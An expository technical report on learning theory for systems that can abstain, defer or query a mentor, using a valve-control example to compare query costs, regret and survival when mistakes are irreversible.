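# Mentor queries, interactive imitation, learning to defer and abstention: guarantees, query costs and permanent mistakes

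## Asking for help, and why permanent mistakes need it

A machine-learning system that is unsure about an input can decline to answer, hand the case to a person, or ask what a competent person would do and follow that. Several mostly separate literatures study these options. Selective prediction covers classifiers that may withhold an answer, and learning to defer covers classifiers that share their cases with a human expert. In interactive imitation learning, a system copies someone's behaviour and can request further demonstrations. In mentor-querying reinforcement learning, an agent can ask for help while acting in an environment that its own actions change. The helper may be a person or another program, and is called an expert, demonstrator, advisor or oracle depending on the literature. This report uses "mentor" for all of them. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for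 Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives the examples of a doctor who supervises AI doctors and a driver who can take over a robotic vehicle in an emergency.

A mentor's time is expensive, so the theory is largely about how much help a learner needs for a given guarantee. That amount depends heavily on whether mistakes can be undone. Most learning theory assumes that the learner can try things, have some go badly, and make up the loss later. This assumption fits surgery poorly, because some surgical mistakes are permanent.

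### A valve with an unknown threshold

Suppose a controller runs a plant for T = 10,000 rounds. In each round it reads a pressure x between 0 and 1 and either opens or shuts a valve. The mentor, an experienced operator, opens the valve exactly when x is at most a threshold θ that the controller does not know. A policy is a rule, like the operator's, that gives an action for every input or state (or for every history of them).

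Suppose the controller does know that the operator follows some threshold. This assumption is called realizability, and it means that the true labelling rule, or the mentor's policy, is in the class of rules that the learner considers. It doesn't imply that the mentor is good, since an operator with a badly chosen θ also satisfies it. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) make this point explicitly in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*.

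Under realizability, every answer from the mentor narrows down θ. If the operator has opened the valve at 0.3 and shut it at 0.7, then θ is at least 0.3 and below 0.7. The thresholds in that range make up the version space, the set of hypotheses that agree with every label seen so far. At a pressure of 0.2 they all predict "open", so the controller can open the valve without any risk. At 0.5 some predict "open" and others "shut". The inputs on which the hypotheses disagree form the disagreement region, which here is everything strictly between 0.3 and 0.7. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) gives the formal definitions. The certainty at 0.2 depends on realizability. If the operator also shuts the valve at very low pressures, for some reason the controller has never considered, then the thresholds' agreement doesn't show that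 opening it is safe.

The consequences of an error come in two versions. In the recoverable version a round with the right setting pays one unit, a round with the wrong one pays nothing, and the next round starts as if nothing had happened. An error therefore costs exactly one unit. (In the notation of imitation learning the recoverability parameter μ, the most that one wrong action can cost if the mentor takes over afterwards, is 1.) In the irreversible version an error can destroy the plant, after which every round pays nothing. This version has two variants:

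- all-fatal: every error destroys the plant;
- graded: an error at pressure x destroys it with probability |x−θ|, so that a mistake close to the threshold is usually harmless and a gross one usually is not.

### Act, abstain, defer or query

The gauge reads 0.5 and the controller cannot tell what the operator would do. It has four possible responses.

| Response | Who sets the valve | Who bears the cost | What the learner observes afterwards |
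|---|---|---|---|
| Act | The controller, on its best guess | The plant, if the guess is wrong | The right answer, only the payoff, or nothing, depending on the setting |
| Abstain | Nobody | Whoever needed a decision | Nothing, or in some models the right answer |
| Defer | The mentor | The learner's side, which pays a fee and also suffers the mentor's errors | Nothing, unless the protocol shares the mentor's decision |
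| Query | The controller, once it knows the mentor's action | The mentor, in time and attention | The mentor's action on this input |

The last column matters more than it may seem to. In the standard model of online learning, an adversary reveals the right action after every round, whatever the learner did, so the learner gets a label even when it guesses wrong. Plaut and colleagues drop this assumption in the 2024 paper. Their payoffs are probabilities of avoiding a catastrophe, and the learner can observe only whether the catastrophe happened. A controller that guesses wrong without causing a catastrophe learns nothing about θ, so all its labels come from queries.

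Abstention varies in meaning between settings more than any other response. In the protocol of Goel and colleagues, the learner sees the true label even when it abstains. The protocol penalizes abstaining on ordinary inputs, but not on inputs that an adversary has inserted into the stream. These rules suit a diagnostic system that refers unusual cases elsewhere, but not a system that controls a valve. A valve is always open or shut, so abstaining is itself an action that keeps the valve where the last round left it.

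A single action can also both defer a decision to the mentor and query the mentor about it. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) gives the agent a special action called delegation. When the agent delegates, the advisor takes a real action in the environment, and the agent sees both that action and the state that follows. But work on deferral counts the mentor's errors against the combined system, whereas work on queries usually takes the mentor's performance as the standard and counts how often the learner had to ask.

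### Heaven or Hell

In many problems, the learner's own actions affect what it faces next. The usual model for these problems is the Markov decision process (MDP), an environment with states and actions in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. An MDP can contain traps, which are states from which the learner can never again achieve good long-run reward. A reset, which returns the learner to the starting state, makes any mistake temporary.

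The usual measure of performance is regret, which is how much less total reward the learner gets than a reference policy would. The reference may be the best possible policy or the mentor's. The usual goal is sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, so the average regret per round tends to zero.

When an environment may contain traps, a learner cannot achieve that goal on its own. Kosoy shows this with two small environments. In the first, action a keeps the agent where it is, with a reward of 1 each round, and action b moves it permanently to a state where the reward is always 0. The second environment is the same with a and b swapped. The learner must make its first move before it has any data to tell the two apart, so better inference does not help. If it plays a with probability q, it falls into the trap immediately with probability 1−q in the first environment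 and q in the second. At least one of these probabilities is a half or more, and in that environment the learner expects to lose at least about half of the available reward, however long the run.

Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in the 2025 paper, but the example is older. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a work on idealised general agents, uses nearly the same pair of environments and concludes that no single agent can perform well in both.

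Theorists avoid the problem of permanent mistakes in several ways. One is to reset the agent at intervals, as most training in simulators does. Another is to assume that every state can be reached from every other, so that there are no traps. A third is to give the learner prior knowledge, either a list of the catastrophic actions or a policy that someone has certified as safe.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* suggests judging the agent on the history it has actually produced, so that the wrong turn into Hell counts as one wrong decision rather than a lifetime of lost reward. The work calls this fairer, since the agent could not have known better. This is a reasonable way to judge the agent, but it fails as a safety standard, because once the agent is in Hell all actions are equally good and its record from then on is perfect. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows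 that an agent can meet a weak form of long-run optimality by steering into a trap where the best policy is simple and the rewards are very low. Kosoy adds that algorithms designed for low regret on the history they actually produce, across a wide enough range of environments, end up entering every trap they encounter, because they include a phase of random exploration.

Asking a mentor is a different way to avoid permanent mistakes. In Heaven or Hell, a single query on the first move is enough. Kosoy argues that the problem cannot be solved without prior knowledge, but that for any task a person can do, somebody already has that knowledge. Much of it is intuitive and hard to specify formally, so it is easier to let the person answer when a case comes up.

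The mentor does not have to be good at the task. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) reports a toy experiment on a ten-by-ten grid with reward dispensers and traps, averaged over 20 runs. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise wandered at random. An agent that left its exploring to this mentor outperformed both the mentor and three agents that explored for themselves, all of which kept exploring until they fell into a trap. The mentor kept the exploration safe, while the agent worked out for itself where the reward was.

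### Why the average error misleads

Suppose the controller now sets the valve wrongly in only 0.1% of rounds. In the recoverable version, it makes about 10 errors in 10,000 rounds and earns about 9,990 units, so few people would think more supervision worthwhile.

In the all-fatal variant, the same controller must get through every round without an error, and its chance of doing so is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%. On average it runs the plant for about 1,000 rounds before destroying it, so it loses nine tenths of the income. To have a 99% chance of surviving the whole run, it would need an error rate of about one in a million per round.

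Learning quickly doesn't solve the problem either. A controller that makes its ten errors in the first hundred rounds and none afterwards has an excellent learning curve when errors are recoverable, but it never reaches round 101 when every error is fatal.

In the graded variant, which is in between, the errors' distance from θ matters as much as their number. If the controller errs in 0.1% of rounds but always within 0.01 of θ, the risk of destruction per round is at most one in 100,000, and the plant has at least a 90% chance of surviving the run.

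Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, show the same effect in simulated robots. A robot arm learned to reposition objects on a table, and the experimenters moved the goal progressively closer to the edge. Among arms trained without resets, the share of test runs that ended with the object permanently out of reach rose from 0.10 to 0.95. Among arms trained with resets, it stayed at zero. The experimenters then fitted a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach. Objects went over the edge as often as before, but no run ended in a permanent loss.

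When mistakes are permanent, the measure has to be survival. Plaut and colleagues define the payoff p in each round as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. By the chain rule of probability, the product of these payoffs is the chance of surviving the whole run, even if the rounds are not independent. Regret is then the mentor's chance of surviving the run minus the learner's. The goal is subconstant regret, which means that total regret, not only average regret, must tend to zero as the number of rounds T grows. A learner that makes √T errors makes 100 in 10,000 rounds and 1,000 in a million, so its average error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% while its total number of errors keeps rising.

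Subconstant regret means that regret approaches zero as the planned length of the run increases. Regret doesn't shrink over the rounds of a single run, because an error in round 5 is still there in round 5,000. But a controller designed to last a million rounds can be more careful from the first round.

### Random pressures and hostile ones

The number of errors or queries in the valve example depends on who picks the pressures. Two numbers describe the difficulty of a class of rules, one for each extreme in how the pressures are picked.

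The VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. It governs learning from random samples. It is 1 for thresholds on [0,1]. A single pressure can get either label, depending on θ. With two pressures, no threshold shuts the valve at the lower one and opens it at the higher one, so the class can produce only three of the four labellings.

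This makes the valve problem easy when pressures are drawn uniformly at random. By round t, the undecided interval around θ has expected length at most 2/t, so over 10,000 rounds fewer than twenty pressures fall inside it on average. A controller that queries on those pressures and acts on the rest never makes an error, so it is safe even when every error is fatal.

The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an adversary who picks the inputs in sequence can force on the best learner. It equals the depth of the deepest "mistake tree" for the class. Each node of the tree is an input, its two branches are the two possible labels, and for every path from top to bottom some rule in the class must fit all the labels along the way. For thresholds on [0,1], the dimension is infinite. *The Dimension of Self-Directed Learning* (2024) builds the tree by halving. The adversary presents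 0.5, waits for the guess and declares it wrong. If that leaves θ below 0.5, it presents 0.25, otherwise 0.75, and it continues with the midpoint of each remaining interval. Some θ always fits all the labels so far, so the controller can be wrong in all 10,000 rounds. If the learner may choose the order of the inputs, it makes at most two mistakes on the same class.

An adversary can force unlimited mistakes only if pressures can be infinitely fine. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (2026) explains that with a finite list of candidate thresholds, the version space is always a run of consecutive candidates, and each label cuts the run in two. An adversary can therefore force ten mistakes with 1,024 candidates, but no more. A real gauge has finite resolution, and 10,000 halvings would need 10,000 binary digits. Still, Blanchard and Kpotufe (2025), in *Distributionally-Constrained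 Adversaries in Online Learning*, call classes with finite Littlestone dimension "somewhat contrived", and much recent work, including theirs, studies settings between random and adversarial inputs. In their analysis, much depends on how much probability the adversary can put on regions where the rules disagree.

A low VC dimension does not always make fatal errors manageable. Suppose the operator opens the valve only when the pressure is inside some unknown interval. The VC dimension is still finite, but a narrow interval can lie between the pressures the controller has asked about. Plaut and colleagues prove that if every error is fatal, any learner whose number of queries is sublinear in T is, in the worst case, almost certain to be destroyed as T grows, even when the pressures are uniformly random.

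The graded variant is easier because each time the adversary halves the interval, the next pressure lies closer to θ, so an error there carries less risk. For thresholds, the same paper proves subconstant regret with sublinear queries against fully adversarial inputs. The proof assumes local generalization, meaning that the mentor's action at one input is almost as good at a nearby input.

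## Classifiers that may decline to answer

If the controller can estimate the probability that its guess is wrong, it can calculate whether to ask the operator. Chow (1970) did this calculation for pattern-recognition systems in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, building on work from 1957. Suppose that declining incurs a loss of c, a wrong answer a loss of C and a right answer no loss. If the best available answer is wrong with probability e, giving it incurs an average loss of eC, so answering is better than declining exactly when e is below c/C. With two possible labels, the better guess is wrong at most half the time, so a classifier should never decline if the loss from declining is more than half the loss from an error.

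In the valve example, the controller declines to answer by querying the operator. Suppose a query costs 0.05 units and the operator is always right (a fallible operator would require a different calculation). In the recoverable version, an error costs 1 unit, so the controller should act on its guess whenever the chance of error is below 5%. In the all-fatal version, an error in the first round forfeits the income of the whole run, 10,000 units, so the limit falls to 0.05/10,000, or 0.0005%. The limit rises as the run goes on because there is less income left to lose, reaching 0.05% with 100 rounds to go and 5% in the last round.

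Chow also related the error rate to the rate of rejection. When the limit drops from 5% to 4%, a classifier starts to reject inputs that it would have answered wrongly between 4% and 5% of the time, so rejecting 1,000 of them prevents 40 to 50 errors. At a limit of 0.0005%, preventing one error takes 200,000 queries. This limit is reasonable even for a run of 10,000 rounds, because 200,000 queries at 0.05 units each come to 10,000 units, which is what the plant is worth.

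How often the controller queries then depends on where its probabilities come from. Suppose the undecided interval runs from 0.3 to 0.7 and the controller considers every θ in it equally likely. If the gauge reads 0.31, opening the valve is wrong only if θ lies between 0.3 and 0.31, a chance of 2.5%. With a 5% limit, the controller acts when the reading falls in the first or last twentieth of the interval and queries in the remaining nine tenths. With a limit of 0.0005%, it queries in all but 1/100,000 of the interval.

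The graded variant needs the more general rule given in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025), which is to decline when the expected loss from answering is at least the cost of declining. An error near either end of the undecided interval is both unlikely and mild, so if the interval is 0.001 long and 10,000 units are at stake, the controller can act in the outer tenth at each end.

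Chow's rule covers a single decision. When labels come only from queries, a query also narrows the undecided interval, which makes some later queries unnecessary. Early in the run, a query is therefore worth more than the rule implies.

### Probabilities of one in 200,000

Chow assumed that the probabilities are known, but a trained classifier only estimates them. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) showed that when the estimates are inaccurate, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. A more common remedy is calibration, which adjusts the estimates until, for example, 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are right. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) calibrates the estimates for agents that write database queries,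 on the grounds that Chow's rule is optimal only with accurate probabilities.

A developer can check calibration at an error rate of 5%. If the true error rate on some group of inputs were 5% or more, the chance of 59 correct answers in a row would be below 5%, so 59 labelled cases without an error are fair evidence that the rate is below 5%. Equally strong evidence that the rate is below 0.0005% requires about 600,000 labelled cases without an error.

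Those counts apply only if the classifier has made no errors. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many cases are needed when it does make errors. Suppose the true error rate is 5% and a developer wants to certify, with 95% confidence, that it is below 10%. The developer needs 179 answered cases for an 80% chance of succeeding. Certifying fifty groups of inputs at once takes 450 cases per group, or 13,407 per group if the true error rate is 9%.

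Suppose the controller estimates its chance of error at one in a million when the true chance is one in a thousand. In the recoverable version, acting is right either way because both numbers are far below 5%. In the all-fatal version, acting on that estimate saves a query worth 0.05 units but loses 10 units on average.

Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, surveys methods that train a second function, the rejector, together with the classifier. The rejector, rather than the classifier's confidence, determines whether to answer. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, who advocated this approach in 2016, argued that confidence thresholds are generally suboptimal unless the classifier is already the best possible one. But a rejector also learns from examples of errors, and there are very few at an error rate of one in 200,000.

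### Answering only when every candidate agrees

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, asked what a classifier can achieve if it must never be wrong. They describe a selective classifier as a pair of functions, one that labels inputs and one that determines whether to release the label. Its coverage is the probability that it answers, and its selective risk is the average loss on the inputs it answers. For example, a classifier that answers 800 of 1,000 inputs and gets 8 of those 800 wrong has a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of 1%. A classifier can reach zero risk by never answering, so the difficulty is reaching it with useful coverage.

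Their classifier keeps the version space, which is the set of rules that agree with every label seen so far. It answers when all these rules give the same label and otherwise declines, without using probabilities. Under realizability and with noise-free labels, the true rule is always in the version space. If all the rules there give an input the same label, that label must be correct, so the risk is zero whatever examples the classifier received.

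No other classifier with this guarantee can answer more often. Suppose another classifier answers an input on which two rules in the version space disagree. Both rules fit all the evidence, so the one that contradicts the classifier's answer could be the true one. If it is, the classifier makes errors under a distribution that El-Yaniv and Wiener construct, where the same examples can turn up and the disputed input has positive probability.

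Coverage is harder to guarantee. For a finite class of N rules and m independent labelled examples, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that, with probability at least 1−δ, the coverage is at least

1 − (N ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

With 1,024 candidate thresholds, 10,000 examples and δ = 1%, this comes to about 93%. The bound requires many examples because it grows linearly with N, while the corresponding bound for an ordinary classifier, which always answers and may err, grows only with the logarithm of N.

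El-Yaniv and Wiener show that no general bound can be much tighter. In their example, each rule labels exactly one input "yes", so a "no" from the mentor eliminates only one rule. For a badly chosen distribution, the share of inputs on which the remaining rules disagree is again of order N/m.

For infinite classes the coverage can be zero, even when the VC dimension is as small as 3, as it is for lines in the plane. In El-Yaniv and Wiener's example, the inputs lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other, and a straight line between the arcs separates the labels. On each side, the lines that fit the examples agree only within a polygon whose corners are sampled points. The arc curves outside that polygon between one sampled point and the next, so the lines almost surely disagree about a new input, however many examples the classifier has. But when the inputs come from a mixture of Gaussian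 distributions, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that the guaranteed coverage for linear classifiers approaches 100% as the number of examples grows.

For linear classifiers, two checks are enough to apply the rule, even when the version space is infinite. The program adds the new input to the examples with a positive label and tests whether a line can still separate the two groups. It then repeats the test with a negative label. If both tests succeed, the input is in dispute and the classifier declines.

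A single wrong label breaks the guarantee. Suppose θ is 0.6 and the operator mistakenly shuts the valve when queried at 0.2. The controller then rules out every θ above 0.2, so it shuts the valve at all higher pressures without querying. It queries only at pressures below 0.2, where the operator's correct answers never contradict the mistake. If pressures are uniformly distributed, the controller is wrong in 40% of the rounds for the rest of the run.

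A year later, El-Yaniv and Wiener's *Agnostic Selective Classification* extended the approach to noisy labels and to classes that may not contain the true rule. The classifier then matches the best rule in the class on the inputs it answers. This guarantee is weaker than making no errors, since the best rule may also make errors. Implementing the method exactly requires solving a computationally hard error-minimization problem.

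### The same rule on two kinds of valve

For threshold rules with independent pressures, asking only about disputed inputs takes few queries. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) gives the argument. In round t, the new pressure is in dispute only if no earlier pressure lies between it and θ. This means it must be either the nearest of the t pressures below θ or the nearest above. Since the pressures are independent draws from the same distribution, each of the t is equally likely to be the latest, so the probability of a dispute is at most 2/t.

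The expected number of queries is at most the sum of these chances. If the first round counts as one certain query, the sum over 10,000 rounds is about 18.6, so the controller's expected total query cost is less than one unit. About half of this sum comes from the first hundred rounds. Over a million rounds, the expected number of queries is below 28.

Now suppose that the operator opens the valve only when the pressure is inside some interval, and that this interval may be empty. If it is empty, the operator always shuts the valve. After 5,000 answers of "shut", the rule "always shut" fits the evidence. So does a rule that opens the valve only in an interval around the current pressure that is too narrow to contain any earlier reading. These rules disagree about the current pressure, and a similar pair of rules will disagree about every new pressure. The controller therefore queries in all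 10,000 rounds and is told "shut" each time, for a total query cost of 500 units.

A controller that tolerated some risk would stop asking much sooner in the recoverable version. After about 60 answers of "shut", it has good evidence that any open interval covers less than 5% of the pressures, and it can start to shut the valve without asking. With a limit of 0.0005%, it would need 600,000 such answers. The limit loosens towards the end of the run, so a controller reasoning this way in the all-fatal variant would stop asking about 160 rounds before the finish. When errors are this serious, a controller that acts once it is confident behaves almost the same as one that waits for unanimity.

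Jiang (2026) proves a general version of this contrast in *Answer or Abstain*. Let K be the cost of an error divided by the cost of declining, which is 20 on the recoverable valve and 200,000 on the fatal one. After n labelled examples, a classifier that must always answer has an average cost of order K/n for both thresholds and intervals. Allowing it to decline reduces this to order 1/n for thresholds, regardless of K. For intervals, it saves no more than a constant factor once n is large compared with K. To bring the average cost down to a tenth of a query fee, a threshold learner needs on the order of ten examples on either valve. An interval learner needs on the order of 200 on the recoverable valve and two million on the fatal one.

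The VC dimension, which is 1 for thresholds and 2 for intervals, does not explain the difference. Jiang traces it to panel systems, which are pairs of groups of labellings, all available in the class, in which changing a single label turns any member of one group into a member of the other. How much a classifier saves by declining depends on how many such neighbours the labellings have. A simpler quantity, the star number, determines the rate when errors are forbidden. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains some default rule and, for each input, a rule that differs from the default on that input alone. The star number is 2 for thresholds but infinite for intervals, because "always shut" can have an exception anywhere. Heinzler reports that a learner that never errs can keep its abstentions sublinear on independent inputs, whatever their distribution, only if the star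 number is finite.

That statement describes the worst case, and most intervals are easier. Suppose the operator's interval covers 1% of the pressures. The controller queries in every round until one pressure lands inside the interval, which takes 100 rounds on average. After that, every remaining candidate interval must contain that pressure, so the controller can treat the two ends as separate thresholds. The whole run takes at most about 140 queries.

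### Paying for labels only where they matter

The perfect selective classifier learns from a batch of labelled examples, while the controller has to query the operator for each label. The controller loses no information by skipping queries where the version space is unanimous, because the operator's answer is already determined there and a label would eliminate no candidates.

The same observation is the basis of CAL, a method in active learning, the study of learners that choose which labels to request. CAL is named after Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, who described it in 1994. The learner goes through a stream of unlabelled inputs and requests a label only if the input lies in the disagreement region. To reach an error rate ε on thresholds, a learner that receives a label for every input needs on the order of 1/ε labels, while CAL needs a number that grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. At an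 error rate of 0.0005%, 1/ε is 200,000 and its natural logarithm is about 12.

Whether CAL saves this much depends on the disagreement coefficient, which Hanneke introduced in 2007. For each r, some set of rules differs from the true one on at most a share r of the inputs, and at least two of these rules disagree on some region of inputs. The coefficient is the largest ratio, over all r, of that region's probability to r. A small coefficient means that when the remaining candidates are all nearly right, they agree on almost all inputs.

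For thresholds with uniform pressures, the candidates within r of the truth lie between θ−r and θ+r. They disagree on a stretch of length at most 2r, and dividing by r gives a coefficient of 2. If the true rule is an empty interval, the candidates within r of it are all the intervals shorter than r. At every pressure, some of them disagree, so the ratio is 1/r, which grows without limit as r shrinks. For an interval that covers 1% of the pressures, the coefficient is about 100, which matches the roughly 100 queries the controller makes before it first finds the interval.

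CAL's label count is roughly the disagreement coefficient times the VC dimension times the logarithm of 1/ε. Heinzler reports that CAL achieves its exponential saving if and only if the perfect selective classifier's coverage rises quickly. This is because both depend on how fast the disagreement region shrinks.

### When the inputs change

The proof that the unanimity rule makes no errors does not depend on the distribution of the inputs, which affects only coverage. If the plant moves to a range of pressures it has never visited, the controller queries more often but still sets the valve correctly. Even an adversary who picks the pressures can at most make it query in every round. With a confidence threshold, however, the developer sets the threshold on one kind of input, and when the inputs change, the classifier may keep answering while its errors rise.

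Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, measured this on language models that choose from a list of options. They fine-tuned two small models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, on four tasks, including sorting news articles by topic. They then used labelled data from those tasks and two others to set limits intended to keep the error rate among answered inputs at 10% or less. They tested each model on nine kinds of changed input, including banking questions with 77 possible categories and lists with a misleading extra option. With three training runs per model, this made 27 tests for each.

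Three of the rules they compared were:

- highest probability: answer if the most likely option is probable enough;
- conformal set: compute a set of plausible options and answer only if it contains a single one;
- learned score: predict the chance of error from several signals, including the number of options and the gap between the two likeliest.

| Model | Rule | Coverage | Errors among answers | Tests above the 10% target |
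|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Highest probability | 43.4% | 16.0% | 15 of 27 |
| 0.6 billion | Conformal set | 53.6% | 24.5% | 14 of 27 |
| 0.6 billion | Learned score | 37.9% | 6.4% | 5 of 27 |
| 4 billion | Highest probability | 55.5% | 7.7% | 5 of 27 |
| 4 billion | Conformal set | 73.8% | 12.1% | 9 of 27 |
| 4 billion | Learned score | 55.8% | 4.8% | 3 of 27 |

The limits for the highest-probability rule and the learned score had a statistical guarantee, valid with 90% confidence if the test inputs resemble the calibration data. The smaller model still missed the target in more than half of the tests under the highest-probability rule. The conformal method's excess errors on answered inputs are less surprising, because it guarantees only that its set contains the right option often enough over all inputs.

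The learned score did much better, although it ranks inputs by risk hardly any better than the highest probability does. Saeed and colleagues suggest that a single limit on the highest probability does not carry over between tasks with very different numbers of options. But even an error rate of 6.4% is far too high where mistakes are irreversible. If every error were fatal, such a system would give about 16 answers on average before it destroyed the plant.

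A stricter limit would not have helped on some inputs. On the banking questions and a set of financial posts, the smaller model was wrong in 30% to 60% of even the 5% of answers it was most confident in. Stricter limits were also hard to certify. In most runs with a target of 5%, the four original tasks provided too little calibration data to support any limit, so the models declined every input.

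Saeed and colleagues also removed the correct option from some of the lists, which violates the assumption that the truth is among the candidates. With the learned score and the 10% target, the smaller model still answered 64% of these questions and the larger one 83%. The models spread their probability over only the listed options, so a wrong option can still look like a confident choice.

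## Sequential predictors that say "I don't know"

A selective classifier's coverage depends on which inputs it receives, and an agent's actions partly determine its inputs. For example, a robot that turns left sees different things from one that turns right. In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) proposed a standard for such learners that makes no assumption about where the inputs come from.

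The framework is called KWIK, short for "Knows What It Knows". An adversary picks the true rule from a class that the learner knows, and picks the inputs one at a time. For each input, the learner either gives an answer or replies "I don't know". A run fails if any answer is more than ε from the truth. The probability of failure must be at most δ, and the number of "I don't know" replies must stay below a limit that does not depend on the length of the run.

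The learner sees a label only after replying "I don't know", so each of these replies is in effect a query. Likewise, the controller of the irreversible valve learns about θ only by asking. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) treats KWIK, with a change in the feedback, as the special case where a mistake has infinite loss and an abstention has finite loss. Chow's ratio c/C is then zero, so the learner may answer only when it is certain.

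### A query for every wrong candidate

For a finite class H with noise-free labels, an enumeration algorithm meets the standard. Like the perfect selective classifier, it predicts only when all remaining rules agree, and it asks for the label whenever they disagree. Each label it receives eliminates at least one rule but never the true one, so it asks at most |H|−1 times, where |H| is the number of rules in the class.

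Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar whose 20 regulars include one instigator and one peacemaker. A fight breaks out whenever the instigator is there without the peacemaker, and the learner has to predict fights without knowing who is who. There are over a million possible groups of regulars but only 380 ways to assign the two roles, so the learner needs at most 379 queries.

Thresholds do much worse. Suppose the gauge has 1,000 possible readings, with one candidate threshold at each, and θ is the highest. The pressure starts at the lowest reading and rises one reading at a time as the plant warms. At the second reading, the lowest candidate predicts "shut" and the other 999 predict "open". The controller asks, receives the answer "open", and eliminates one candidate. The same thing happens at every later reading, for a total of 999 queries. At 0.05 units each, they cost about 50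 units.

A controller that memorized the operator's answer for each reading would ask 1,000 times and would need to assume only that the operator is consistent. Knowing that the operator follows a threshold therefore saves one query here. Ten queries would have been enough if each pressure had fallen in the middle of the remaining candidates, but the learner doesn't choose the pressures.

The halving algorithm makes no queries. It follows the majority of the version space, so each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, and with 1,000 thresholds it makes at most nine mistakes. It needs feedback on when it was wrong, which the payoff provides on the recoverable valve. There the nine mistakes cost 9 units, far less than the 50 units for queries. On the all-fatal valve, the halving algorithm's first mistake loses a plant worth 10,000 units, so spending 50 units on queries is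 much better.

Any KWIK learner can become a learner that never asks by guessing whenever it would have said "I don't know", and it then makes at most as many mistakes as it would have asked questions. Converting in the other direction can require far more questions than the original learner made mistakes. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) gives the example of rules that label a single n-bit input "yes" and everything else "no". A learner that guesses "no" until it is wrong makes at most one mistake, because that mistake reveals the rule. A KWIK learner may have to ask about 2^n − 1 inputs, which is more than a million when n is 20.

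Noise increases the number of observations a KWIK learner needs, even when there is only one input. To estimate the probability that a biased coin lands heads, the learner needs (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ) observations, which is about 1,060 for an estimate within 0.05 (ε) with 99% confidence (δ = 0.01).

### R-max goes where its model is uncertain

Li and colleagues developed KWIK to explain why certain reinforcement learning algorithms explore efficiently. One of them is R-max, which Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002. R-max records what happens each time it takes a given action in a given state. Once it has enough observations to estimate the transition probabilities accurately, it treats that state-action pair as known. Until then, it plans as if the pair led to the highest possible reward.

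Because of this optimism, the agent's plan is close to optimal if it uses only known pairs, and otherwise the agent soon reaches an unknown pair and learns something. The number of pairs and the number of visits each one needs are both limited, so the agent's policy is far from optimal on only a limited number of steps. In KWIK terms, each transition probability is the unknown bias of a coin. For n states and m actions, the total number of "I don't know" replies is of order (n²m/ε²) ln(nm/δ).

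A small navigation task in the same paper shows why the agent should seek out what it doesn't know. Three paths lead from a start to a goal, and the cost of each edge depends on three unknown weights. The agent takes the middle path first, at a cost of 13. An ordinary regression fitted to those observations can estimate a cost of 14 for each of the other two paths, in which case the agent takes the middle path forever, even though the top path has a cost of 12. A KWIK learner detects that the data so far don't determine the cost of one kind of edge on the top path. It temporarily assumes that this cost is zero, tries the path and finds that it has the lowest cost.

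Li and colleagues call this assumption "a safe thing to assume provisionally". It is safe in their task because the agent returns to the start after every trip, so the worst outcome is one trip by a poor route. If the unknown edge led over a cliff, an agent that made the same assumption would go over it.

In Heaven or Hell, R-max does worse than a coin toss. Suppose action a keeps the agent in Heaven with a reward of 1 per round, and the agent tries a first. After enough tries, it counts a as known, but action b is still unknown. If R-max assumes a maximum reward even slightly above 1 and plans far enough ahead, it rates b above a and takes b. The agent therefore ends up in Hell whichever action leads there. R-max would also need many tries of b to count it as known, but the first try is irreversible.

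The same "I don't know" can trigger a query instead of a visit. The learner's hypotheses should then be about what the mentor would do, since the learner can find out the mentor's action without acting itself. In Heaven or Hell, the hypotheses would be that the mentor always plays a or always plays b, and the enumeration algorithm makes the single query that the problem requires. *Reliable prediction*, a page on AI alignment, proposes using KWIK this way in a system that predicts human answers where it expects to be reliable and gathers more training data elsewhere. *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*, by Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison, combines a teacher's demonstrations with exploration, using learners that mix KWIK with the mistake-counting approach.

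### What one mistake buys

Sayedi and colleagues asked how many fewer queries a learner needs if it may make up to k mistakes. In their version of the framework, the learner sees the correct label after every round, even when it answered.

For k = 1, their algorithm answers each input with the majority of the version space if fewer than √|H| rules are in the minority. Otherwise it queries the mentor. Each query before the first mistake eliminates at least √|H| rules, so there are at most √|H| such queries. A mistake leaves fewer than √|H| rules, and the learner then switches to the enumeration algorithm, which needs at most another √|H| queries. The total is at most 2√|H|, or 63 for the 1,000 thresholds. Adjusting the cut-off as the version space shrinks lowers the limit to about √(2|H|), or 45.

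The refined figure comes from a well-known puzzle in which someone with two identical eggs must find the highest floor of a building from which an egg survives a fall, in as few drops as possible. With one egg, the only safe method is to go up floor by floor, as the controller did with the rising pressures. With two, the person can skip floors, because if the first egg breaks, the second can be used to test the skipped floors one by one. In general, k allowed mistakes correspond to k+1 eggs, and the number of queries is at most (k+1)|H|^(1/(k+1)).

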